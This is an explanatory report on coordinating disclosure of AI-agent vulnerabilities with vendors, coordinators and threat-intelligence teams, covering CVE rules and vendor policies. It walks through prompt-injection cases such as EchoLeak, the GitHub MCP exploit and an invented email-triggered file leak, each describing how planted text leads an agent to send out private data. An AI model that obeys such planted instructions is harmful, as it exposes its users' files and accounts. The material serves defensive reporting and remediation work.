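# Coordinating with threat-intelligence teams before publishing vulnerabilities in AI agents

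## What coordinated disclosure is and who takes part

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of privately reporting a security flaw to whoever maintains the affected software, so that a fix can be ready before the public learns of the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the process as repeatedly deciding what to do with the information and who else to tell, until no further action is needed and no one else needs to know.

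CERT/CC finds that most vendors and researchers have a reasonable routine for coordinated disclosure when the vulnerability is in a laptop, a server or the software that runs on them, but it expects AI systems to force changes. For AI agents, one possible additional participant is a threat-intelligence team, which tracks attackers and their methods and turns what it learns into warnings and detection rules, the patterns that security tools use to recognise an attack in traffic or logs.

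### Agents and prompt injection

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, files or code. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can use the result of one action to choose the next. In May, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with five partner agencies and noted that organisations were increasingly using agents in mission-critical environments.

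Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then treats as instructions. The term dates from 2022. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the cause in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing language models with databases. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a careful programmer can guarantee that it will never run a customer's typed-in name as a command. A language model receives both in one stream of text, with no such separation, and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it.

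Developers can make this harder, for example by training models to prioritize their real instructions or by marking outside text as data. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness, and he would rather developers treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit what it can do. If he is right, a fix for an agent's flaw will often restrict one tool or one way of sending data out, and leave the underlying weakness in place.

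Misleading text is dangerous when an agent has tools. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. The standard example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which Sotiropoulos (2026) uses as a real-life case in *Agentic Security*. An email could lead Copilot to leak data using the victim's permissions, without the victim clicking on anything. A chatbot with no mailbox access and no way to send data out could have produced a wrong summary, but not a leak.

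### Who takes part

CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the roles of finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator. One organisation can hold several of them, and CERT/CC has held all five at different times.

The finder of a flaw and its reporter are usually the same person or organisation, called the discoverer here. At the start, the discoverer knows more about the flaw than anyone else, including what it exposes and who has already heard about it. Some discoverers want credit or a bounty, and others only want the flaw fixed. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* warns maintainers that discoverers have interests of their own. Discoverers often know little about the vendor's side. When Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) talked to AI flaw researchers for *FLARE-AI*, many did not know which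 reporting channels existed, even at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The vendor is whoever maintains the affected product, which for an open-source project may be a handful of volunteers. Vendors know the code and can best estimate how long a safe fix will take. They want time to build it, and they often want secrecy too. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists trade secrets and bad press as reasons some prefer to keep everything private. Many vendors have never handled a report before, and CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial.

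A coordinator is a third party, such as CERT/CC, that helps discoverers and vendors reach each other and agree on dates. It knows whom to contact and may know that another vendor has the same problem. It aims to have every affected party ready at the same time. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written by CISA with agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, describes coordinators as well placed to handle complicated cases with many parties. Coordinators that are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can also assign CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities.

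CERT/CC's list does not name threat-intelligence teams, so they fall under "other roles". Yet they may know whether anyone is already exploiting a flaw, which the discoverer and vendor cannot easily find out. A recent example involves flaws in the PHP programming language that were made public in October 2026. Syed and Khan (2026) write in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reported attempts to exploit them that predated the disclosure, though it was unsure whether the attempts had succeeded on real systems. Threat-intelligence teams want details early enough to write detection rules and search old logs. Without those details, they may not recognise an attack they are looking at. Some projects handle agentic security and threat intelligence in separate groups, as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance,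 does with its initiatives in the two areas.

Users, whom CERT/CC calls deployers, know which version of the agent they run, which mailboxes and folders it can access, and what would break if they switched it off. They want a fix that works and enough warning to install it, but they are normally the last to hear about a vulnerability.

These gaps in knowledge cause practical problems. A vendor may think it has two months to rewrite a vulnerable component before anyone exploits it, while an analyst elsewhere, unaware of the flaw, is trying to explain strange outgoing traffic from the same component.

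### Coordinated disclosure and its alternatives

In coordinated disclosure, the discoverer reports the flaw privately and the parties agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until a set date. The disclosure window is the time between the private report and the discoverer's planned publication date, and its length varies by policy. During the embargo, the parties may give early notice, telling selected defenders about the flaw before the public. They often label what they share under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) to show how widely recipients may share it. The guidance from CISA and its partners is labeled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may pass it on.

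A discoverer can also publish everything at once, usually including a proof of concept, which demonstrates that the flaw can be exploited. The vendor may find out at the same time as everyone else or not at all. The case for this approach, as CERT/CC describes it, is that users learn how exposed they are and can demand action, and other researchers can check the finding, which a vaguer notice may not allow. Some open-source projects similarly handle security problems in public so that more people review the flaw and test the proposed fix. The objection is that attackers can read the same post before a fix exists.

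A discoverer or vendor can also stay silent indefinitely, hoping that attackers will not find the flaw. It is hard to test whether this works because, as CERT/CC points out, flaws that people kept secret are by definition missing from the data. But CISA and its partners note that malicious actors may discover a flaw independently. They also advise vendors against silent fixes, which repair a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes, and cite CERT/CC's view that users are far less likely to install an update when nobody has told them why it matters. A vendor could instead warn only its own customers in private, but it would need to know who they all are, and an open-source project generally does not.

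In coordinated disclosure, the parties keep a vulnerability secret for a while and then publish it, though they can still hold back the proof of concept. CERT/CC's *Principles of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the aim as letting defenders act without increasing attackers' advantage. These goals conflict when the parties decide whom to tell. CISA and its partners warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak, even by accident, and that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk. A threat-intelligence team is one more participant, so what it knows has to be worth the added risk of a leak.

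### Six events and the orders they can take

*A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2021 report by Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, presents a way to compare how disclosures go. It reduces each case to six events. The definitions below follow CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, a web version of that part of the model.

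| | Event | When it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| V | Vendor aware | The vendor knows of the flaw, by whatever route |
| F | Fix ready | The vendor has a fix that would work if users had it |
| D | Fix deployed | The fix is running on the affected systems |
| P | Public aware | The public knows the flaw exists |
| X | Exploit public | Anyone can find enough detail to reproduce the attack |
| A | Attacks observed | Someone has evidence of real attacks that use the flaw |

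Householder and Spring deliberately distinguish X (an exploit is public) from A (attacks have been observed), which are easy to confuse. An exploit that an attacker keeps private does not count as X, so if investigators find it in malware after a break-in, A has happened but X has not. A also depends on someone noticing the attacks. If no one does, the case looks as if A never occurred. Detecting such attacks is a large part of what threat-intelligence teams do.

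CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* shows that only 70 of the 720 conceivable orders of the six events can occur in the model. Causality rules out most of the others, because a vendor cannot prepare a fix for a flaw it doesn't know about, and nobody can deploy a fix that does not exist. V must therefore come before F, and F before D, which leaves 120 orders. Two assumptions that Householder and Spring make remove another 50. They assume that vendors know at least as much as the public, so if the public learns of the flaw first, the vendor learns of it immediately afterwards. They also assume that a public exploit reveals the flaw to the public, so if X comes before P, then P follows at once.

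CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* lists twelve preferences for judging which of the 70 histories are good for users. Each is a preference for one event to happen before another. Nine of them put the defenders' steps (V, F and D) before publication, a public exploit and attacks. Two more put public awareness before exploits and attacks, because users who must install a fix themselves need to know that there is a reason to. The last puts a public exploit before attacks, because attackers have a bigger advantage when they use a method nobody else has seen. CERT/CC stresses that it takes no position here on whether people should publish exploits.

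Here are some of the possible orders, with the number of preferences each one meets. The last column gives the chance of each order if every next event were picked at random, with equal chances, from those still possible.

| Order | In plain words | Preferences met | By luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| V F D P X A | Users have the fix before the public hears | 12 | 0.26% |
| V F P D X A | The vendor publishes with a fix, and users install it in time | 11 | 0.26% |
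| V F P A D X | The vendor publishes with a fix, and attackers get there first | 9 | 0.26% |
| P V F D X A | Someone publishes without warning but gives no exploit, and defenders win the race | 9 | 1.39% |
| X P V F D A | Someone publishes an exploit without warning, and defenders still win | 5 | 6.25% |
| X P V A F D | Someone publishes an exploit without warning, and attacks come before a fix | 3 | 12.5% |
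| A X P V F D | Attacks come first, before the vendor knows anything | 0 | 8.33% |

The count is only a rough guide, because Householder and Spring rank one order above another only when it meets every preference the other meets and at least one more. By that test, neither of the two orders that score nine ranks above the other.

The table is still useful for judging the alternatives to coordination. A discoverer who starts by publishing an exploit can reach five at most, even if everything afterwards goes well. One who keeps the vulnerability secret indefinitely triggers none of the events, and the first may well be an attack. The luck column shows that the worst order is 32 times as likely as the best, so a good outcome takes work. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) applied the model to measured histories of a varied set of vulnerabilities and found generally less skilful disclosure than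 in data from a single vendor.

The best order is much easier to reach for hosted agents than for self-hosted ones. A hosted agent runs on the vendor's servers, where one fix protects every user, while users install and update a self-hosted agent themselves. As CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* explains, a hosted vendor can go straight from a ready fix to a deployed one without telling the public. With installed software, users generally have to hear about the fix before they can deploy it, so public awareness (P) nearly always comes before deployment (D). In practice the maximum for installed software is therefore eleven, and once the vulnerability is published, users have to update before attackers exploit it.

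### An invented case

Suppose an open-source project makes an ordinary office agent that sorts mail, drafts replies and looks things up in company documents. About 40,000 organisations have installed it on their own machines, and the maintainers also sell it as a hosted service. A researcher discovers that an incoming email can cause the agent to disclose files it has access to. She reports this privately to the maintainers on Monday 4 January 2027.

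V has now happened, and as far as she knows nothing else has. That is a good start, but 42 of the 70 possible orders begin with V, and they meet anywhere from three to all twelve preferences.

For the hosted customers, the maintainers can aim for the best order, which is to write a fix, deploy it and then publish. The 40,000 self-hosting organisations have to learn of the update and install it themselves. Because the project's code is public, a fix that protects the hosted customers this week may show a careful reader where the flaw is while every self-hosted copy is still vulnerable. CERT/CC lists comparing software versions as one way the public can find out about a vulnerability.

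The six-event model needs some adapting to cover this. Householder and Spring first treated "fix deployed" as a single yes-or-no status for the whole case. CERT/CC now tracks that status separately for each deployer, which for the office agent means 40,000 statuses, plus one for the hosted service. The model also records the order of events but not the time between them, a limitation that CERT/CC acknowledges. If the last organisation updates an hour before the first attack, the case scores the same as if that organisation had updated a year before.

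The researcher cannot tell whether A has already happened. The maintainers could search the logs of their hosted service, if they kept enough of them, but they cannot check the 40,000 installations that other people run.

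## Deciding whether an agent's flaw is a vulnerability and who must fix it

When the office agent's maintainers open the researcher's report on 4 January, they first have to decide whether she has found a fault in their product, a weakness that all language models share, or a risky setting that some user chose. Even a real fault may be someone else's to fix, because an agent usually combines one company's model with software and tools from others. If the maintainers decide wrongly, they might close a report they should have acted on, or wait weeks for a fix from a company that can't provide one.

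### Fault, known weakness or user setting

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, bind every organisation that assigns CVEs. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Although written for software in general, they also give workable tests for agents.

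Whether a flaw goes beyond the known weakness of language models depends on what the attacker gained besides a changed answer. If planted text only makes the agent write a poor summary, the report shows little more than the confusion between data and instructions, which David C expects nobody will ever completely fix. The rules treat filters similarly. Bypassing an inherently imperfect filter is normally not a vulnerability unless the filter is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific bug. If the attacker obtains files or triggers an action without authorization, the flaw has a security impact beyond the known weakness. David C's CV example is borderline because nothing leaks, but a candidate changes a decision that belongs to the recruiter.

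Testing a fresh copy with the default settings can show whether a user's setting caused the problem. If the problem disappears, and an authorised user caused it by making a well-documented change, CNAs should not call it a vulnerability. If it remains, the vendor's defaults are at issue. CNAs should generally treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially when the resulting behaviour is surprising or poorly documented. They may make an exception for defaults whose risks are widely known. The CVE Program warns that decisions about defaults are more open to dispute than others.

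Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* lists three conditions that together make data theft by prompt injection possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. If an agent's default settings provide all three, its vendor will struggle to blame the user.

The remaining flaws are product faults, where an outsider gets something they have no right to on a default installation. CNAs should assign a CVE to such a fault whether or not a fix exists.

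The product is at fault if, in the researcher's test, a newly installed copy of the office agent reads her email, opens files in the company's document store and sends their contents to an outside address without needing anyone's approval. If the document store was off by default and the manual clearly warned against combining it with outside mail, the maintainers could fairly attribute the leak to the user's settings.

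### Finding the party that can fix it

An agent normally involves four parties. The model provider supplies the language model. The agent's vendor supplies the framework, the software that connects the model to its tools and carries out the actions it selects. The tool server's supplier, which may be another vendor, gives the agent access to one service, such as a mailbox. The deployer installs the agent and grants it permissions. Researchers can change one part at a time to find out which party's part the flaw depends on.

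| Party | Test | Result for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Swap in another company's model. Does the flaw disappear? | No, other models follow the planted text too |
| Agent or framework vendor | Limit which tools the agent can combine, or require approval before data leaves. Does the flaw disappear? | Yes, the files stay inside |
| Tool server's vendor | Call the tool directly, without a model. Does it give out more than the account may see? | No, it returns only files the user may open |
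| Deployer | Restore the default settings. Does the flaw disappear? | No, a fresh copy has it |

So the office agent's maintainers have to fix this flaw. They might still tell the model provider, which could train its model to resist that kind of text, but they shouldn't delay their own fix until it does.

The tests do not always identify one party as responsible. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes how an agent connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, could leak a user's private work. The agent used GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. An outsider could post an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, in a user's public project. When the user asked the agent to look through the open issues, text in that post could lead it to read the user's private projects and publish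 details from them. In the demonstration, the agent revealed the names of private projects, as well as the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

Invariant Labs used Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop but concluded that the problem affected any agent using the GitHub MCP server, whatever the model. This largely clears the model provider of responsibility. The server was also working as designed. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that it is a separate open-source tool that acts through the user's own account, so it can reach whatever the user can. Invariant Labs found no flaw in its code and concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching the server.

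The agent's vendor also provided a safeguard, since Claude Desktop asked users by default to confirm each action. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the leak by checking what they approve, though the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow". Responsibility does not rest only with those users, because a safeguard that people routinely switch off is weak, and a vendor that knows this could still require approval whenever an agent moves from a private project to a public one.

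Invariant Labs recommended restricting an agent to one project per session. The company sells software that enforces such limits, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the limit is simple and would have stopped this leak. It also matters under the CVE rules. When a product is vulnerable because it relies on another product's functions, CNAs must determine whether those functions can be used securely. If they can, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own CVE, and if not, one CVE covers them all. A one-project limit suggests that secure use is possible. On that reading, each agent that mixes public and private projects without asking is a separate case for its own vendor to fix, while the vendor of an agent that asks by default can reasonably argue that the agent is not vulnerable.

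### What vendors agree to accept

Even when a discoverer has found the right vendor, its policy may exclude the flaw. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure and bug-bounty policies of 264 AI vendors listed by the market-research firm Gartner in nine AI-related product categories. They searched each company's website, the main bug-bounty platforms and the web for a way to report flaws, and found none for 96 vendors (36%).

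The researchers collected policy documents from the other 168 vendors and divided the documents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Only 48 vendors, 18% of the whole sample, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 excerpts and labelled them by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 excerpts and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of them then labelled the rest.

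The counts show how often policies that mentioned a type of flaw accepted or excluded it. Model extraction means copying a model through its answers, and jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation failures | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
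| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The samples are small, and the 71% for prompt injection comes from only 14 mentions. But the pattern is useful to anyone writing a report, because the same agent flaw can fall under several of these headings. Piao and colleagues found that vendors most reliably accept flaws described by the security rule they break, so the office-agent researcher would do better to call the flaw she found "unauthorised access to company files" than "prompt injection". Under one policy in the study, AI flaws qualified only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. Many agent flaws would meet that condition, but most chatbot jailbreaks would not.

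Vendors that excluded AI flaws most often objected that the reporter had shown no real impact (eight vendors) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five cited results that nobody could reproduce reliably. Two, including OpenAI, said such problems "cannot be fixed directly". This objection is fair when applied to a model's tendency to follow planted text, but much weaker when a vendor can remove the agent's ability to send files out.

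Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles:

- Proactive vendors (46) say how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage reports and explain what they want. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists, and eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct AI issues to a separate channel that pays no reward.
- Silent vendors (115) have a reporting channel but have not updated their own policies for AI.
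- Restrictive vendors (103) are mostly the 96 with no channel at all. The other seven explicitly refuse reports about AI.

Vendors may fix AI flaws even if their policies don't mention them. The policy for the coding tool Cursor did not mention AI flaws, yet its vendor had fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. The researchers followed policy changes only up to August 2025, when vendors were quickly adding AI terms, so the 18% is probably too low for today. And since Gartner lists established products, we can learn little from the study about small open-source projects like the one behind the office agent.

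### Sending one flaw to several parties

If an agent's flaw involves several vendors, the discoverer usually has to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had 7 to 53 fields. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but there was little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors whose models might share the flaw. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked whether the flaw was already public, though recipients said they needed to know this to set priorities.

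FLARE-AI is an open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. Its developers used feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations. People who find flaws wanted a short form and recipients wanted detail, so only six fields are required. The form has up to 30 fields in all and shows only those that fit the case.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the normal process stops and the form directs the person to specialist authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine the type of report. The office-agent flaw has caused no known harm but could help an attacker, so it would be reported as a vulnerability.

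The discoverer then names the affected systems, and the software uses those names to suggest recipients, such as the model's developer, a coordinator like CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents. The discoverer chooses who receives the report, or downloads it and sends it by hand. By default the service keeps no copy. The recipient's software can read the report and convert it to the organisation's own format. The design also allows different levels of access, with full technical details for developers and only public information for incident databases.

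This would save the discoverer a lot of typing, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. Naming a model adds its developer as a recipient even if the fault lies in the framework. Each unnecessary recipient increases the risk of a leak during an embargo, so it makes sense to run the four tests before choosing recipients. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work flaws that spread through a supply chain, for example from a model into the products built on it. They have tried the form with security researchers and fixed points of confusion, but haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

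### When an agent's flaw gets a CVE

CVEs once covered only software that customers controlled or could install themselves, a rule that would have excluded every purely hosted agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, criticised the rule as a poor fit for a world moving to cloud services. The CVE Program's governing board voted on rewritten rules in April 2024, and CNAs can now assign CVEs to significant flaws in hosted services even when customers don't need to act.

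Under the current rules, a CNA should assign a CVE if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or soon will be public, and the product falls within its scope. It must not refuse solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If the vendor is a CNA, it gets the first chance to decide. But once the flaw is public, a vendor that declines or stays silent for 72 hours loses that first chance, and a higher body in the CVE Program must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

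Three flaws in LangSmith, LangChain's platform for building and testing AI applications, show how this has worked in practice. One, called AgentSmith, let a malicious agent on LangChain's public hub capture the prompts, documents and API keys of anyone who tried it (an API key is a password that one program uses to access another). According to The Hacker News (2025), the security firm Noma Security reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, LangChain deployed a fix on its servers on 6 November, and the flaw became public in June 2025. It had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 but, as BeyondMachines notes, no CVE identifier.

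Miggo Security later found a flaw that could let an attacker take over LangSmith accounts. It reported the flaw on 1 December 2025. LangChain fixed the hosted service by 15 December and released a patch for self-hosted copies on 20 December. This flaw did get a CVE, and so did one in LangSmith's developer kit, which loaded material that strangers had put on the public hub but did not warn developers about the risk. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists the developer kit flaw as published on 27 May.

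| Flaw | Affected software | Did users have to update? | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSmith | Hosted service | No | None |
| Account takeover | Hosted service and self-hosted copies | Self-hosting users only | CVE-2026-25750 |
| Missing warning in developer kit | Kit that developers install | Yes | CVE-2026-45134 |

AgentSmith closely resembles the developer-kit flaw. Both exposed people to a stranger's material from the same hub, and LangChain's fix for AgentSmith included a new warning. They differ most obviously in who had to install something. With only three cases from one vendor, it is hard to be sure that this difference decided the matter, and LangChain may have changed its practice between 2024 and 2026. Still, the pattern looks much like the old rule.

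The GitHub hijack shows another way a flaw can end up without a CVE. Invariant Labs gave no CVE in its account, and it was unclear which product a CVE would cover, because the server had no faulty code and no single vendor could fix the problem. The AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reproduces the account, so the case has a public record, but security teams that check their software against lists of CVEs would miss it.

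The CVE Program is trying to make such decisions more consistent. Its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a draft playbook on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get CVEs. The group behind it found that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which fits the office agent. Under the current rules, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision should lean towards assigning a CVE.

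More organisations may also start assigning CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial that lets leading AI companies assign CVEs to flaws they discover in other people's products. If the vendor is a CNA, they have to leave the decision to the vendor. Otherwise, they have to wait 72 hours in case another CNA assigns one. The trial is about AI companies as discoverers, so it won't by itself bring more flaws in agents into the system. The Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation has planned a numbering authority specifically for agents, which could help more directly. Under the CVE rules, such an authority needs an approved scope, and vendors that are CNAs still get the first say over their own products. The new authority would therefore be most useful for the many small agent projects and tool servers whose maintainers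 are not CNAs.

### Fixes without an advisory

Critics accuse AI vendors of paying discoverers, fixing flaws on their own servers and never publishing an advisory, the notice that tells users about a flaw. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 40% of vendors ran bug-bounty programmes, and 33 programmes published rewards that covered AI flaws, but the study did not track what vendors published after a fix. Wiz's *Increasing transparency in cloud security* supports part of the accusation, noting that nobody expected cloud providers to share data about the flaws they found and repaired. Wiz is a cloud-security company and gains from concern about such flaws, but AgentSmith fits its description, since more than seven months passed between the fix and the public account.

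None of this shows how common the practice is, since flaws that stay secret never enter the data. Outsiders can't easily check afterwards either. Longpre and colleagues point out that users often can't tell which version of a hosted service they are using, or reproduce a flaw once the vendor has fixed it.

Vendors argue that one fix on the server protects everyone, so an advisory would take up customers' time and might give attackers ideas for attacking similar products. This is a good argument when the flaw existed only on the vendor's servers and the logs show that nobody exploited it. The CVE rules allow vendors to withhold an advisory in such cases, since CNAs "should" publish serious flaws but don't have to. However, a vendor that keeps a flaw secret can't give it a CVE, because CNAs must reject any CVE whose flaw stays private.

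But a server-side fix does not always protect every user. Users who had copied a malicious AgentSmith agent into their own company's systems risked leaking data continuously, with no sign that someone was intercepting it. The fix on LangChain's servers also could not recover an API key that had already leaked. Those users needed to delete the copy and replace their keys. Unless LangChain warned them privately, they had no reason to do so until June 2025, and a threat-intelligence team had nothing to look for in old logs.

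So the decision depends on whether anyone outside the vendor still has something to do or check after the fix. The CVE rules contain much the same test. CNAs should publish a flaw and assign it a CVE if it could cause significant harm or if others need to act or assess their risk. By that standard, AgentSmith should have received a CVE.

Publishing a flaw that requires no customer action need not burden customers much. SecurityWeek reported that Google Cloud would assign CVEs to critical flaws in its services even when customers did not need to act, and would tag them "exclusively-hosted-service". Customers can filter out the tagged CVEs, while researchers and threat-intelligence teams still get a record.

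The office agent's maintainers can't use that tag, because the rules forbid it when a flaw also affects software that customers run themselves. Because 40,000 organisations need to update, the maintainers should plan for a public advisory and a CVE from the start. If they aren't a CNA, they can request a CVE number from a CNA whose scope covers their project. Their hosted customers may need a separate message if the logs show that someone's files have already left the service.

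## Reporting to the vendor and setting the deadline

The office agent's maintainers will want to reproduce the flaw before they fix it, which is harder with an agent than with ordinary software. An agent may follow the planted text on one run and ignore it on the next, so a maintainer could repeat the researcher's steps exactly and see nothing wrong. Her report therefore has to describe what she ran and how often the attack worked. It should also give the date she plans to publish.

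### What to put in the report

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers who find flaws in its own systems to report each flaw separately and to include its type, severity and location, the steps to reproduce it, evidence such as scripts or screen recordings, and any plans to publish. When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software, it typically sends a summary of the impact, the affected versions and, where feasible, a ready-made test environment, according to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

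Neither list mentions the model version, the tools an agent had or how often the attack worked. For an agent flaw, the researcher should add all of these. Her report on the office agent might include the following, with invented values:

| What to include | Office agent |
|---|---|
| Agent version | Release 3.2, newly installed |
| Model | Provider, exact model version and settings |
| Configuration | All defaults, with no approval needed before data leaves |
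| Tools and permissions | Mailbox, document store and web access, on one test account |
| Dates of the runs | 2 and 3 January 2027 |
| Success rate | Files leaked in 14 of 20 runs with the planted text, and in 0 of 20 with a harmless email |
| Data exposed | Three marked test files, sent to an address she controls |
| Who knows, and her plans | Nobody else knows; she plans to publish on 3 February |

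The dates matter because a provider can update a hosted model between her test and the maintainers' test. If the attack then fails, they need to know whether their product changed or the model did.

Maintainers can use an attack's success rate to decide how many times to try it. If an attack works on 30% of runs, a maintainer who tries it five times has a 17% chance (0.7^5) of seeing no leak and might close the report. Piao and colleagues found that some vendors already exclude AI flaws because nobody can reproduce them reliably. A report with a measured success rate therefore has a better chance of being accepted than one with a single striking screenshot.

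The same arithmetic applies to testing the fix. If the attack fails in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. A hundred failures out of a hundred would lower that limit to about 3%. Even at 3%, one email to each of the 40,000 organisations would produce around 1,200 leaks, and an attacker can send each of them more than one. Retesting can't replace a fix that removes the agent's ability to send files out.

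The runs with a harmless email show that the planted text caused the leak. Syed and Khan propose a strict version of this check for software in general, in which the problem must appear in the vulnerable version but not in a matched harmless test or in the fixed version. They also want a separate organisation to repeat the tests. For an agent, each yes-or-no result becomes a rate over many runs.

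The researcher need not finish all this before contacting the maintainers. Under Syed and Khan's scheme, a private report can go out on credible but incomplete evidence once a person has reviewed it, while a public advisory can require more. They tested the scheme only on cases they constructed, but this part is sensible because there is no fixed version to test on the first day, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of reporting.

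She should use made-up files to show what the flaw exposes. Anthropic requires researchers to go no further than they must to prove a flaw, to stay out of other people's accounts and to keep none of the data they reach. If they see real data by accident, they should say so in the report. She should send the report through a private channel. OpenAI avoids public bug trackers by default when it reports flaws, and a public post about the office agent would put all 40,000 self-hosted copies at risk.

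### Incoming and outgoing reports have different rules

A company may have an inbound policy for flaws that outsiders find in its products and an outbound policy for flaws that it finds in other people's products. The two are easy to confuse, especially when the same company is known for both.

Under its February 2025 terms for inbound vulnerability reports, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and investigate promptly, but sets no date after which the researcher may publish. It supports researchers' right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing, but they must not reveal even the flaw's existence to the public or any third party until Anthropic gives written notice. Its bug-bounty terms include a similar condition. OpenAI also aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, and asks researchers to keep the details private while it works on a fix.

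A discoverer who has accepted Anthropic's inbound terms would need its permission before bringing in a threat-intelligence team, because the team is a third party. They could still report similar flaws to other vendors, which Anthropic explicitly allows and encourages. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, avoids this restriction by refusing to use any reporting channel that binds it to confidentiality. A discoverer who may want to notify a threat-intelligence team early should read the channel's terms before submitting anything.

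Anthropic's inbound policy also excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses" and adversarial testing of its models. The company has a separate address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety concerns. This is another reason to lead with the leaked files.

### Outbound policies compared

In an outbound policy, the discoverer tells vendors in advance how long they will have. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws the company finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software it has permission to examine. OpenAI's outbound policy covers both kinds. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets the terms for a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* differs slightly because CERT/CC acts mostly as a coordinator.

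The table gives Anthropic's terms as they will apply from 1 January 2027.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Project Zero | CERT/CC | Zenity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline if there is no fix | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | None | 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| Extra time | 14 days if the vendor is making progress | No set rule | 14 days if a fix will arrive by then | Negotiable, for example if a standard must change | At Zenity's discretion |
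| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days, plus up to 7 more | May publish, no set date | 7 days, plus up to 3 more | Usually sooner, no set date | No separate deadline |
| Full details after a fix | 30 days later | No set wait | 30 days later | No set wait | Possibly at once |
| Vendor is silent | Contacts a coordinator after 15 days, publishes at the deadline | May publish or tell official bodies | Publishes at the deadline | Publishes at the deadline | Tries again after 15 days, may publish at the deadline |
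| Vendor disagrees | Usually accepts the vendor's severity rating | May publish | Publishes if the vendor won't fix it | Includes the vendor's statement | May publish with the vendor's comment |
| Others who may hear early | A coordinator, or other projects with the same flaw | National response teams, CISA and similar bodies | Nobody, by default | Trusted parties who can help, and critical infrastructure at risk | None named |

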